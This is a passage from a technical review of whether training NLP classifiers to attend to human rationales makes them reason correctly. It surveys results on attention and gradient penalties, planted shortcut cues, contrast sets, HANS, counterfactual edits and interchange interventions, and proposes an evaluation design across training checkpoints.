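The penalties made little difference on SST but often helped on unfamiliar datasets, as expected if they discourage shortcuts that work only in the training data. However, the order penalty was the best penalty on MNLI and the worst on other reviews, so a researcher who chose a penalty after seeing the results would overstate its benefit. The inference model also had a lot of room to improve without any penalty, since an ordinary BERT classifier can reach about 90% accuracy on e-SNLI.

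The sentiment gains didn't depend on people marking individual reviews. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the rationales with general lists of sentiment words, accuracy on the three other review datasets was slightly higher. Such lists push a model towards cue words like "superb" and "dull" but don't show how to combine them. The gains on other reviews therefore aren't evidence of better inference, though they may well show that the model relied on more general cues. The word lists did worse than rationales on tests with small edits that change a sentence's meaning, where combining words matters more.

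Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained one BERT network to select words and another to classify the text from the selection. The penalty applied to the selected words, not to gradients or attention. Penalising every disagreement with the human marks equally gave worse accuracy than an ordinary BERT classifier on two of three datasets. The best variants for each dataset did better:

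| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | BERT given only the rationale | Best trained variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.1% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 90.2% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 89.7% | 73.9% | 90.1% |

The gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant, and the best variants came from a search over 36 to 72 models per dataset. In all three variants, the second network could read the whole text, with each word tagged as selected or not. Because it could ignore the tags, even the gains on MultiRC and FEVER don't show that it used the selected words.

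### Does the model rely more on the marked words?

A penalty on attention changes attention, but the model may not rely on the marked words any differently. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by training with a penalty on one kind of attribution score and measuring how well other kinds agreed with human rationales. The table shows the AUC against those rationales on SST, where 0.5 is chance. ALTI tracks how much each token contributes as the layers mix information.

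| Penalty on | Attention | Gradient×input | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.356 | 0.507 | 0.590 |
| Attention | 0.786 | 0.506 | 0.645 |
| Gradient×input | 0.446 | 0.538 | 0.617 |

The attention penalty raised attention's AUC from well below chance to well above it, while gradient×input's AUC stayed at chance. ALTI's AUC rose somewhat, so the model may have relied slightly more on the marked words, but far less than one would infer from its attention weights. Penalising gradient×input raised its own AUC by only 0.03, less than the variation between runs. A penalty on attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, raised rollout's own AUC only from 0.279 to 0.287.

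The last layer's attention is easy to change because it is so close to the output. At that layer, a model can attend to the position of "superb" and use information stored there from other words in the sentence.

Kamp and colleagues report that, in work by Ferreira and colleagues, guiding a model with rationales also did not necessarily improve its performance outside the training domain. The gains in *ER-TEST* therefore don't always appear, and when they do, they may have causes other than greater reliance on the marked words.

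### Random tokens as a control

In *BERT, are you paying attention?* (2026), Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues added a control that earlier studies lacked. They trained one model to attend to the human rationale in each text and another to attend to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, taken from outside the rationale where possible. If the content of the rationale matters, training on the random tokens should help less.

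The researchers fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, on four datasets: long film reviews, SST, HateXplain, and VAST (comments for or against a topic). They varied the training data from 100 examples to the full set, tuned *λ* for each setting, and averaged results over three runs. They also tested every model on other datasets for the same task.

Attention penalties helped most when training data was scarce, and they often helped outside the training domain, though not for models trained on HateXplain. But random tokens frequently worked as well as human rationales. With 500 film reviews, BERT's average F1 without a penalty was 0.74. These are the scores with each kind of penalty:

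| Penalty | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Order | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Every penalised model beat the unpenalised one, whichever tokens the penalty favoured. The unpenalised model's score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so at least part of the gain may come from avoiding failed runs. With the full set of 1,472 reviews, the unpenalised model scored 0.92 and the others scored between 0.88 and 0.95.

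Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as noise, making the training data harder to memorise. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the model could fit them only by memorising. Models without a penalty began to memorise after about 70 to 100 steps. Models with a penalty did not, and their curves looked much the same whether the penalty used human-annotated or random tokens. This is good evidence that a penalty can prevent overfitting without providing any information about the task.

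The human rationales may also have had only a weak influence on training. For three of the five penalties, the team converted the marks into a target that gives each marked token only about 2.7 times the weight of an unmarked one. An average film review has 489 tokens, 33 of them marked, so a model that matched the target exactly would put only 16% of its attention on the marked tokens, which make up 7% of the review. However, the attention-mass penalty has no such limit, and its results were similar.

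The team then used SHAP to check whether the models relied more on the rationale. Across the experiments, changes in attention did not lead to corresponding changes in the SHAP scores. For example, with the full SST training set, the KL-divergence penalty raised BERT's attention AUC from 0.49 to 0.83, but its SHAP AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.61. SHAP can miss real changes too, as it did in the bird images, but Ferreira and colleagues got the same result with gradient×input.

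### A planted punctuation cue

Human rationales were more useful when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. In positive reviews, they turned full stops and question marks into exclamation marks. In negative reviews, they turned full stops and exclamation marks into question marks. Some test reviews had ordinary punctuation, and others had the cue flipped, so that positive reviews had question marks. The table gives BERT's F1, averaged here over the five penalties:

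| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No penalty | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50% | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When 75% of the training reviews had the punctuation cue, human rationales raised F1 on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.77, much more than random tokens did, so the content of the rationales can matter. But the same models scored zero on flipped reviews, which means they almost always followed the cue. Apparently the penalty helped BERT learn sentiment words as well as the cue, but BERT used those words only when the cue was absent.

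These models also show that a penalised measure can be misleading. With the squared-error penalty and the cue in 75% of training reviews, BERT's F1 on flipped reviews was 0.01, even though its attention AUC was 0.69, against 0.49 without a penalty. The AUC, on its own, would suggest that BERT had come to focus on the evidence.

DeBERTa depended less on the cue. When 25% of the training reviews had the cue, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.51 on flipped reviews. With the absolute-error penalty, it scored 0.73 when the penalty used human rationales and 0.52 when it used random tokens. Scores varied so much between the three runs that this difference could be due to chance.

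The punctuation cue was also a favourable case for human rationales, because annotators had marked words that express an opinion about the film, and attending to those words meant attending less to the cue. In e-SNLI, annotators can mark the cue itself, such as the word "nobody", and a penalty would then push a classifier towards it. The additive classifier would already incur little of this penalty. Explanation regularisation can therefore discourage a shortcut only if it lies outside the rationale.

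### Which models and rationales benefit?

Kamp and colleagues applied an attention penalty to four models of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They used fourteen tasks from six datasets, some of which have several versions. The average F1 over three runs improved on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. In total, F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as would be expected if the penalty had no effect.

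Some of the gains are probably real. For BERT, five of the six improvements were consistent across resampled runs, compared with three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. BERT benefited most on a task that asks whether a sentence makes an argument. Its F1 rose by 14% when the test sentences came from new topics, but by only 1% when they came from the training topics. This fits the idea that rationales steer a model away from topic words, but ModernBERT showed no consistent gain on either version, and Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit. There was no random-token control, so even BERT's improvement may not be due to the rationales.

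Training with rationales might help more when the rationales contain enough evidence on their own. The three datasets in *What to Learn, and How* follow this pattern. Training with rationales helped most on MultiRC, where BERT did better with the rationale alone than with the full text, and least on e-SNLI, where BERT did much worse with the rationale alone.

The pattern mostly disappeared with more datasets and models. Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency as the drop in the correct label's probability when the model sees only the rationale. For BERT, the penalty tended to help more when this drop was smaller, but the correlation (−0.49) was based on only six data points and was far from statistically significant. The other models showed weak correlations or none.

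For individual examples, the relationship even seemed to reverse. In most cases, the models were more accurate on the 10% of examples with the largest drops than on the 10% with the smallest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the surrounding words more than the rationale's value for training. But part of this result follows from how the drop is calculated. The probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 with the full text, which means the model already got that example right.

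### Differences between demographic groups

Average agreement with rationales can also hide differences within a dataset. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) grouped HateXplain posts by the people they target, such as women, refugees or Muslims, and measured how well integrated gradients matched human rationales in each group. With BERT, AUPRC ranged from 0.47 for posts about refugees to 0.58 for posts about women.

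They then trained RoBERTa with an extra output that predicts which words annotators marked. They also added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the targeted group from RoBERTa's internal representation, while RoBERTa is trained to make that prediction difficult. The gap in the table is the highest group AUPRC minus the lowest.

| Training | Accuracy | AUPRC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
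| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and rationales | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on rationales raised agreement slightly but hardly narrowed the gap, while the adversary did the reverse. The training did not optimise the attributions directly, so the rise in agreement from 0.55 to 0.58 is somewhat better evidence of a real change than it would otherwise be. However, the differences in accuracy are all small, and Talukdar and colleagues elsewhere report an accuracy of 69.2% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on the same task. The discrepancy between that figure and the table is several times larger than any of the gains in the table.

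A classifier can therefore agree better with annotators on average but still agree much less on posts about one group than on posts about another. This does not prove that it reasons worse about those posts, because annotators may mark them less consistently and small groups give noisier estimates. But to draw conclusions about a particular group, a researcher has to calculate the share for that group.

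### After optimisation, the share is weaker evidence

A high rationale share is evidence of the intended inference only insofar as it is more common in models that make the inference than in models that don't. Suppose 80% of the models that make the inference have a high share after ordinary training, but only 20% of the others do. Observing a high share then quadruples the odds that a model makes the inference. If a penalty raises these figures to 95% and 90%, the same observation multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

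Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT on HateXplain with a penalty on a single attention head, one of the 144 components that compute attention weights in the model. These are their results beside published figures for BERT without the penalty:

| | BERT | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
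| Overlap with rationales (F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| AUPRC of attention | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Macro F1 on the labels | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |

Overlap with human rationales quadrupled, although agreement measured by AUPRC fell slightly. Classification performance hardly changed. Removing the most-attended words affected the prediction slightly less than before, so the greater overlap did not make attention a better guide to which words the model used.

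Srinivas and Fleuret proved that logit gradients can change without any change in the predictions, so gradient penalties can have the same problem. Ordinary training does not particularly favour such changes, but a penalty on logit gradients does. Researchers who train with a penalty should therefore judge the result by something the penalty did not optimise, such as accuracy when a known cue is flipped.

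### A failed penalty does not discredit the measure

A rationale share could be a useful sign of inference in models trained only on labels, even if forcing it up has no benefit. The penalty changes what produces the share, so its effects are weak evidence about models trained without it. Most of these experiments penalised attention, so their results are even weaker evidence about gradients.

A penalty can also fail for reasons unrelated to the measure. Kamp and colleagues point out that the model may already rely on the marked words, or that the penalty may make it rely less on shortcuts that had raised its test score. In the second case, a penalty that worked as intended would lower accuracy on test data with the same shortcuts.

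To find out whether the share is informative in ordinary models, researchers would have to compare many of them to see whether those with higher shares also do better where shortcuts fail. Herrewijnen and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison and found that, across their experiments, models with higher F1, both inside and outside the training domain, also had SHAP scores that agreed better with human rationales. But much of this may reflect the difference between models that had learned the task and models that had barely started. Without a penalty, BERT had an F1 of 0.57 and a SHAP AUC of 0.33 after training on 100 film reviews, and an F1 of 0.92 and a SHAP AUC of 0.61 after training on the full set. A more informative comparison would use models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data but different accuracy when the cues change.

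## Which tests can tell inference from reliance on cue words?

To find out whether a classifier compares "five" with "ten", a researcher can change one of the numbers and see whether the answer changes as it should. This takes two edits to the pair about the children playing soccer. One replaces "Five" with "Ten" in the premise, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. The other replaces "ten" with "eight" in the hypothesis, which leaves the correct label as contradiction. A classifier that got the original pair right can respond in four ways:

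| Answer after "Five" → "Ten" | Answer after "ten" → "eight" | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | It compares the numbers, or checks whether both sentences contain the same number word |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | It takes any number in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction |
| Entailment | Another label | It has memorised "five" with "ten" as a contradictory combination |
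| Contradiction | Another label | It takes the word "ten" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction |

A wrong answer to either edit is evidence that the model isn't comparing the numbers, but two right answers don't prove that it is, because a model that only matches number words would also get both right. Further edits can rule out matching. The premise "Five children playing with ten dogs chase after a ball" contains the word "ten" but still contradicts the hypothesis. The original premise entails "There are more than three children playing" although the two sentences share no number.

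A deletion test can show that the answer depends on "ten", but an edit also shows whether the answer changes to the right label.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied this idea to ten datasets. Experts on each dataset, usually its creators, made small changes to test examples that typically changed the correct label. An example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. *Consistency* is the percentage of sets in which the model gets every version right. These are some of the results, in percent (F1 for the questions about numbers):

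| Task | Model | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions about numbers in a passage | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence | Parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited examples while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points, so the models' drop was not simply due to harder examples.

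Consistency can reveal a failure that the two accuracy figures don't show. If the parser's errors on original and edited sentences were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.647 × 0.460, or 30%, of the sets, but it did so in only 17%. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser tended to give the same answer whatever followed "with", so it often got one sentence right and the other wrong. For the film reviews, unrelated errors would give a consistency of 79%, close to the actual 78%.

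Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing one shows that a model does not do the task as intended, but passing one cannot confirm that it does, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

### Edited inference pairs

None of those ten datasets covers natural language inference. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers edit pairs from SNLI to fit each of the two labels that were originally incorrect. Some workers changed only the premise and others only the hypothesis, and all had to avoid unnecessary changes. For a premise about a lady with a baby and four other children, one worker turned a contradiction into an entailment by changing "The lady has three children" to "The lady has many children". Other workers then checked the labels.

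| Classifier | Training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| BERT | 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| BERT | 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| LSTM, hypothesis only | 500,000 original pairs | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |

Editing the premise gives a stricter test than editing the hypothesis, because it changes the label but leaves the cue words in the hypothesis, so they point to the wrong answer. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 15.4% on examples with edited premises, less than half of what it would get by always choosing the most common label. It scored 53.2% on examples with edited hypotheses, where the people editing could write new cue words.

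BERT scores 54.3% on edited premises, far above 15.4%, so it must use the premise in many pairs. But it scores 36 points lower than on the original pairs. Some of that loss may come from odd sentences. For example, one editor made "A tall person on a bike" follow from the premise by placing the cyclist in a competition "for people above 7 ft".

Training on edited pairs raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points compared with training on the same number of original pairs. This may be a real improvement, but training on edits also makes them a weaker test, much as penalising attributions makes the rationale share a weaker test. Researchers should therefore test on kinds of edits that the classifier has not seen in training.

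### Noise on marked and unmarked words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether human rationales mark the words that a classifier should learn from. They start from a simple regression in which the label depends only on a feature *x*₁. A second feature, *x*₂, correlates with *x*₁ because the two share a cause. With clean data, the regression gives *x*₂ a weight of zero. If random noise with variance *v* blurs *x*₁, and every other variance and coefficient is 1, the weights become

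weight of *x*₁ = 3 ÷ (3 + 2*v*)  and  weight of *x*₂ = *v* ÷ (3 + 2*v*)

With *v* = 3, both weights are one third, so the regression relies on *x*₂ as much as on the real cause. If rationale words are like *x*₁, adding noise to them should push a classifier towards shortcuts and hurt it most on other datasets. Noise on the remaining words should do less harm on those datasets and might even help.

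The team replaced either the marked or the unmarked words in the training data with random words, then trained BERT on the result. They used only examples labeled entailment or contradiction, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test data | No noise | Marked words replaced | Unmarked words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 91.6% | 71.9% | 85.4% |
| Edited premises | 72.7% | 51.4% | 70.4% |
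| Edited hypotheses | 84.7% | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| MNLI | 75.6% | 53.3% | 70.8% |

Without the marked words, BERT still labeled 72% of pairs from the same dataset correctly but did little better than guessing on pairs from other datasets. The unmarked words evidently contain cues that work only within that dataset.

The last two columns are harder to compare fairly. The team kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of these have far more marked words than unmarked ones, so replacing the marked words destroyed more of the text. Film reviews avoid this problem because most of their words are unmarked. In the film-review experiment, noise on the marked words lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews by 31.4 points, while noise on the unmarked words lowered it by 13.6. Noise on unmarked words was predicted to improve accuracy, and it did for a linear classifier, by 1.5 points on Yelp,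 but not for BERT.

The pattern disappeared when the team used gradients or attention weights to choose the "marked" words in the reviews, which is a reason not to substitute high-gradient words for human rationales. However, each result comes from a newly trained classifier, as in ROAR, so it does not show how an existing classifier uses the words. A classifier that only adds up cue words would also do worse if noise replaced those words.

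### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test for the word-matching shortcut. It has 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. They trained BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it got 95–99% of the entailed pairs right but did far worse than guessing on the rest:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
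|---|---|---|---|
| All the words overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | 16% |
| The hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | 16% |

Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and other pairs (77%), so their errors did not come from treating word overlap as a sign of entailment. MNLI's training set probably encouraged this shortcut in BERT, because it has 2,158 entailed pairs with complete word overlap and only 261 non-entailed ones.

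When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. They then withheld some templates from the added data to test whether BERT had learned something general. BERT now recognised that "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although the added data contained no such swaps and its accuracy on them had previously been 0%. But its accuracy on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. A model can therefore score perfectly on the kinds of examples it was trained on while relying on a new shortcut.

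Fine-tuned classifiers still had this weakness in 2025. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs.

Current large language models do much better. All eight that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested correctly labeled at least 93% of the new pairs, which lacked the usual cues. Each premise came with one hypothesis per label, so the same premise appeared with different correct labels, as it does when people edit only the hypothesis. On the harder ANLI dataset, Grok 4.7 scored 77.9%, compared with 56.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large.

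These models still benefit from cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from new MNLI-style pairs, the models' accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. BERT's scores from 2019 and 2020 are thus a poor guide to what current models can do. They remain relevant to small fine-tuned classifiers, which much of the research on rationales uses.

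### Swapping internal states

Edit tests cannot separate two computations that give the same answers on every tested pair. An *interchange intervention* looks for the comparison inside the model. The researcher first proposes how the model might work. For example, it might determine whether the two counts match, store the result, and then take account of any "not" in the hypothesis. Two pairs can test this:

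- **Pair A:** "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are not ten children playing". The counts differ and the hypothesis has a "not", so the label is entailment.
- **Pair B:** "Three children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are three children playing". The counts match and there is no "not", so the label is again entailment.

The intervention has four steps:

1. Run the model on pair B and save its internal state at one layer and one token position, such as the fourth layer at "three" in the hypothesis.
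2. Run the model on pair A, but overwrite the state at the corresponding position, "ten", with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and record the answer.
4. Compare the answer with the prediction. If the saved state means "the counts match", the "not" in pair A should now make the answer contradiction.

Both pairs are labeled entailment, so copying a finished answer from B to A could not produce a contradiction. Copying only the number "three" could not either, because three differs from both five and ten. If the answer becomes contradiction, the state probably holds the result of the comparison. It might instead hold both numbers, which a later layer must then compare.

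*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used this method on artificial sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm had produced the labels by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step, so the researchers knew which intermediate results to look for. On the hardest version of the test, BERT scored 88.5% and an LSTM 46.3%.

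For each intermediate result, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs that the model labelled correctly and swapped states between every two of them, for a million swaps per location. They then looked for the largest group of pairs in which all swaps gave the answers the algorithm predicted. For almost every intermediate result, this group was a substantial part of the sample in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. BERT's best location for the relation between the sentences' objects was in the fourth layer, at the adjective in the premise. They conclude that BERT partly carries out the algorithm.

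They also compared the interventions with two methods that need less computation. *Probing* trains a small classifier to read information from an internal state. Probes found the relation between the objects at nearly every location, but swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few, so a state can contain information that the model never uses.

Integrated gradients agreed better with the interventions. In pairs that differed in only one position, the states at that position received more attribution than those at a randomly chosen position, and locations where swaps succeeded generally had high attribution. But attribution does not show what a state represents. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2, so integrated gradients assigns 7 to both. Replacing a unit's value with its value from another input would show which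 two numbers it adds.

### Objections to interchange interventions

The result for BERT depended on unusual training data, which included labelled pairs of phrases as well as pairs of whole sentences. The phrase pairs taught BERT the intermediate results directly, and without them its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a structured inference in a network, but not that training on labelled sentence pairs alone would produce one.

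The size of the largest group can also make a model look better than it is, because a group needs only one swap that should change the answer. Most of the others could be swaps that should change nothing, and a location that doesn't affect the model's answer passes all of those. Geiger and colleagues also calculate the success rate among swaps that should change the answer, which is more informative.

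The team could not feasibly test every location, so it searched a restricted set. A failed search may mean only that the result is stored elsewhere. The best of many locations may score highest partly by luck, so researchers should confirm it on new pairs. A copied state may also put the model into a condition that no real text would produce, a problem that deletion tests share.

The method also needs a precise proposal for how the inference works. Such a proposal is easy to write for an inference involving "five" and "ten", but harder for the inference that a man who leans over a truck is touching it.

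Researchers can train a network to pass an intervention test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) notes that BERT represented the phrase relations only partially, and proposes teaching it to represent them fully. This training may produce better models, but a high intervention score would then be weaker evidence of what ordinary training does.

### Agreement with rationales and recoverable circuits

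If a high rationale share were a good sign of a particular internal mechanism, models that agree better with people should also have mechanisms that are easier to find. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, using base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned to detect biased sentences in US news. Experts had marked the words that made a sentence biased, about 1.7 tokens per biased sentence. The team trained each model once on labels alone and once with an added penalty that pushed attention towards those words.

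They used AUC to measure how well three attention-based scores agreed with the experts. They also looked for a *circuit*, meaning a small set of attention heads that the prediction depends on. To find it, they masked the marked words, then restored the original outputs of the most influential heads while the rest of the model processed the masked text. *Retention* is the fraction of the original gap in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences that this restores. *Rescue* is the gap with only those heads restored, minus the gap when the model reads the full text but those heads receive their masked values. The table shows the results for 30 heads and the highest of the three AUC values.

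| Model | Training | Best AUC | Original gap | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Labels | 0.58 | 0.306 | 0.57 | 0.091 |
| BERT-base | With penalty | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.57 | 0.038 |
| BERT-large | Labels | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| BERT-large | With penalty | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.006 |
| RoBERTa-base | Labels | 0.69 | 0.126 | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| RoBERTa-base | With penalty | 0.67 | 0.087 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
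| RoBERTa-large | Labels | 0.62 | 0.047 | 0.07 | 0.019 |
| RoBERTa-large | With penalty | 0.66 | 0.071 | 0.03 | −0.035 |

Chen and colleagues found no consistent relation between agreement and retention. The rank correlation in the table is −0.31 for retention and −0.05 for rescue, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

The highest retention, 0.92, means little because there was almost no gap to recover, and rescue for the same model is slightly negative. The team measured these gaps with a separate linear classifier trained on the model's final state, and this classifier hardly distinguished the two kinds of sentence in BERT-large. Thirty heads are about a fifth of the heads in a base model but only 8% of those in a large one, which gives smaller models an advantage on retention.

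The study is also only indirect evidence about gradients and inference, because none of its scores is an input gradient and a circuit's size does not show whether the model makes a sound inference. A model could detect one cue word with a few heads or spread a real comparison over many. Still, the results suggest that agreement with rationales cannot replace examining the mechanism.

### A design for tracking inference across checkpoints

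Fayyaz et al. and Dhayalkar tracked attributions and accuracy during training. Adding edits and interventions at the same checkpoints would show whether the inference develops along with the share of attribution on rationale tokens.

Much of the data already exists. The e-SNLI annotations cover the SNLI test pairs, and Kaushik and colleagues have edited versions of about 400 of them. A researcher can calculate the share of attribution on the annotated tokens in the original pairs, then test the same classifier on the edits. All of those edits change the label, so the researcher would have to write others that keep it. Gardner and colleagues report one to three minutes per example for most datasets, so writing one extra edit for each pair would take 7 to 20 hours.

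At every checkpoint, the researcher would measure three things:

- **Rationale share.** The researcher compares it with the share on equally many random unmarked words from the same sentences, which shows whether the model just favours the premise or the hypothesis. The other two controls are a cue-only classifier, such as one that sees only the hypothesis, and a copy trained on shuffled labels.
- **Edit accuracy.** This is the percentage of sets in which the classifier gets the original pair, the label-changing edit and the label-keeping edit all right. Random guessing among three labels would score about 4%, and always giving the same answer would score 0%.
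- **Intervention score.** This is the percentage of swaps giving the predicted answer, counting only swaps that should change it. A location that the model ignores scores 0%. The researcher finds the best location on half of the pairs and calculates the score on the other half. Pairs that the model labels wrongly before the swap count as failures, so that every checkpoint is scored on the same pairs.

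The following invented results are for two classifiers whose rationale shares rise in exactly the same way, well above all three controls:

| | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale share, both classifiers | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Edit accuracy, first classifier | 4% | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| Intervention score, first classifier | 0% | 5% | 45% | 70% |
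| Edit accuracy, second classifier | 4% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Intervention score, second classifier | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The first classifier's results would support the conclusion that it learned the inference, because it responds correctly to edits and the swaps locate a comparison it uses. The second classifier's results would count against that conclusion, because its gradients moved to the marked words but it still fails when the correct answer given those words is different. Even in the first classifier, most of the rise in the share comes in the first epoch, before edit accuracy is high, so a developer who watched only the share would have concluded too early that the model had learned the inference.

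If edit accuracy rises but the intervention score does not, the model's behaviour is evidence of inference, but the researcher has either tested the wrong part of the model or proposed the wrong mechanism. If both rise while the attribution share stays flat, the model has learned the inference and the share does not reflect it.

The design would be more convincing if it kept some kinds of conflict, such as colours or places, out of the training data and reported edit accuracy on them separately. BERT's failure on the withheld passives shows why success on familiar kinds is not enough. Repeating the training with many seeds would also help. If the runs with the largest rise in rationale share also have the largest rise in edit accuracy, developers could use the share as an easily computed early indicator for that model and task. Otherwise, the share would add little to the edit test.
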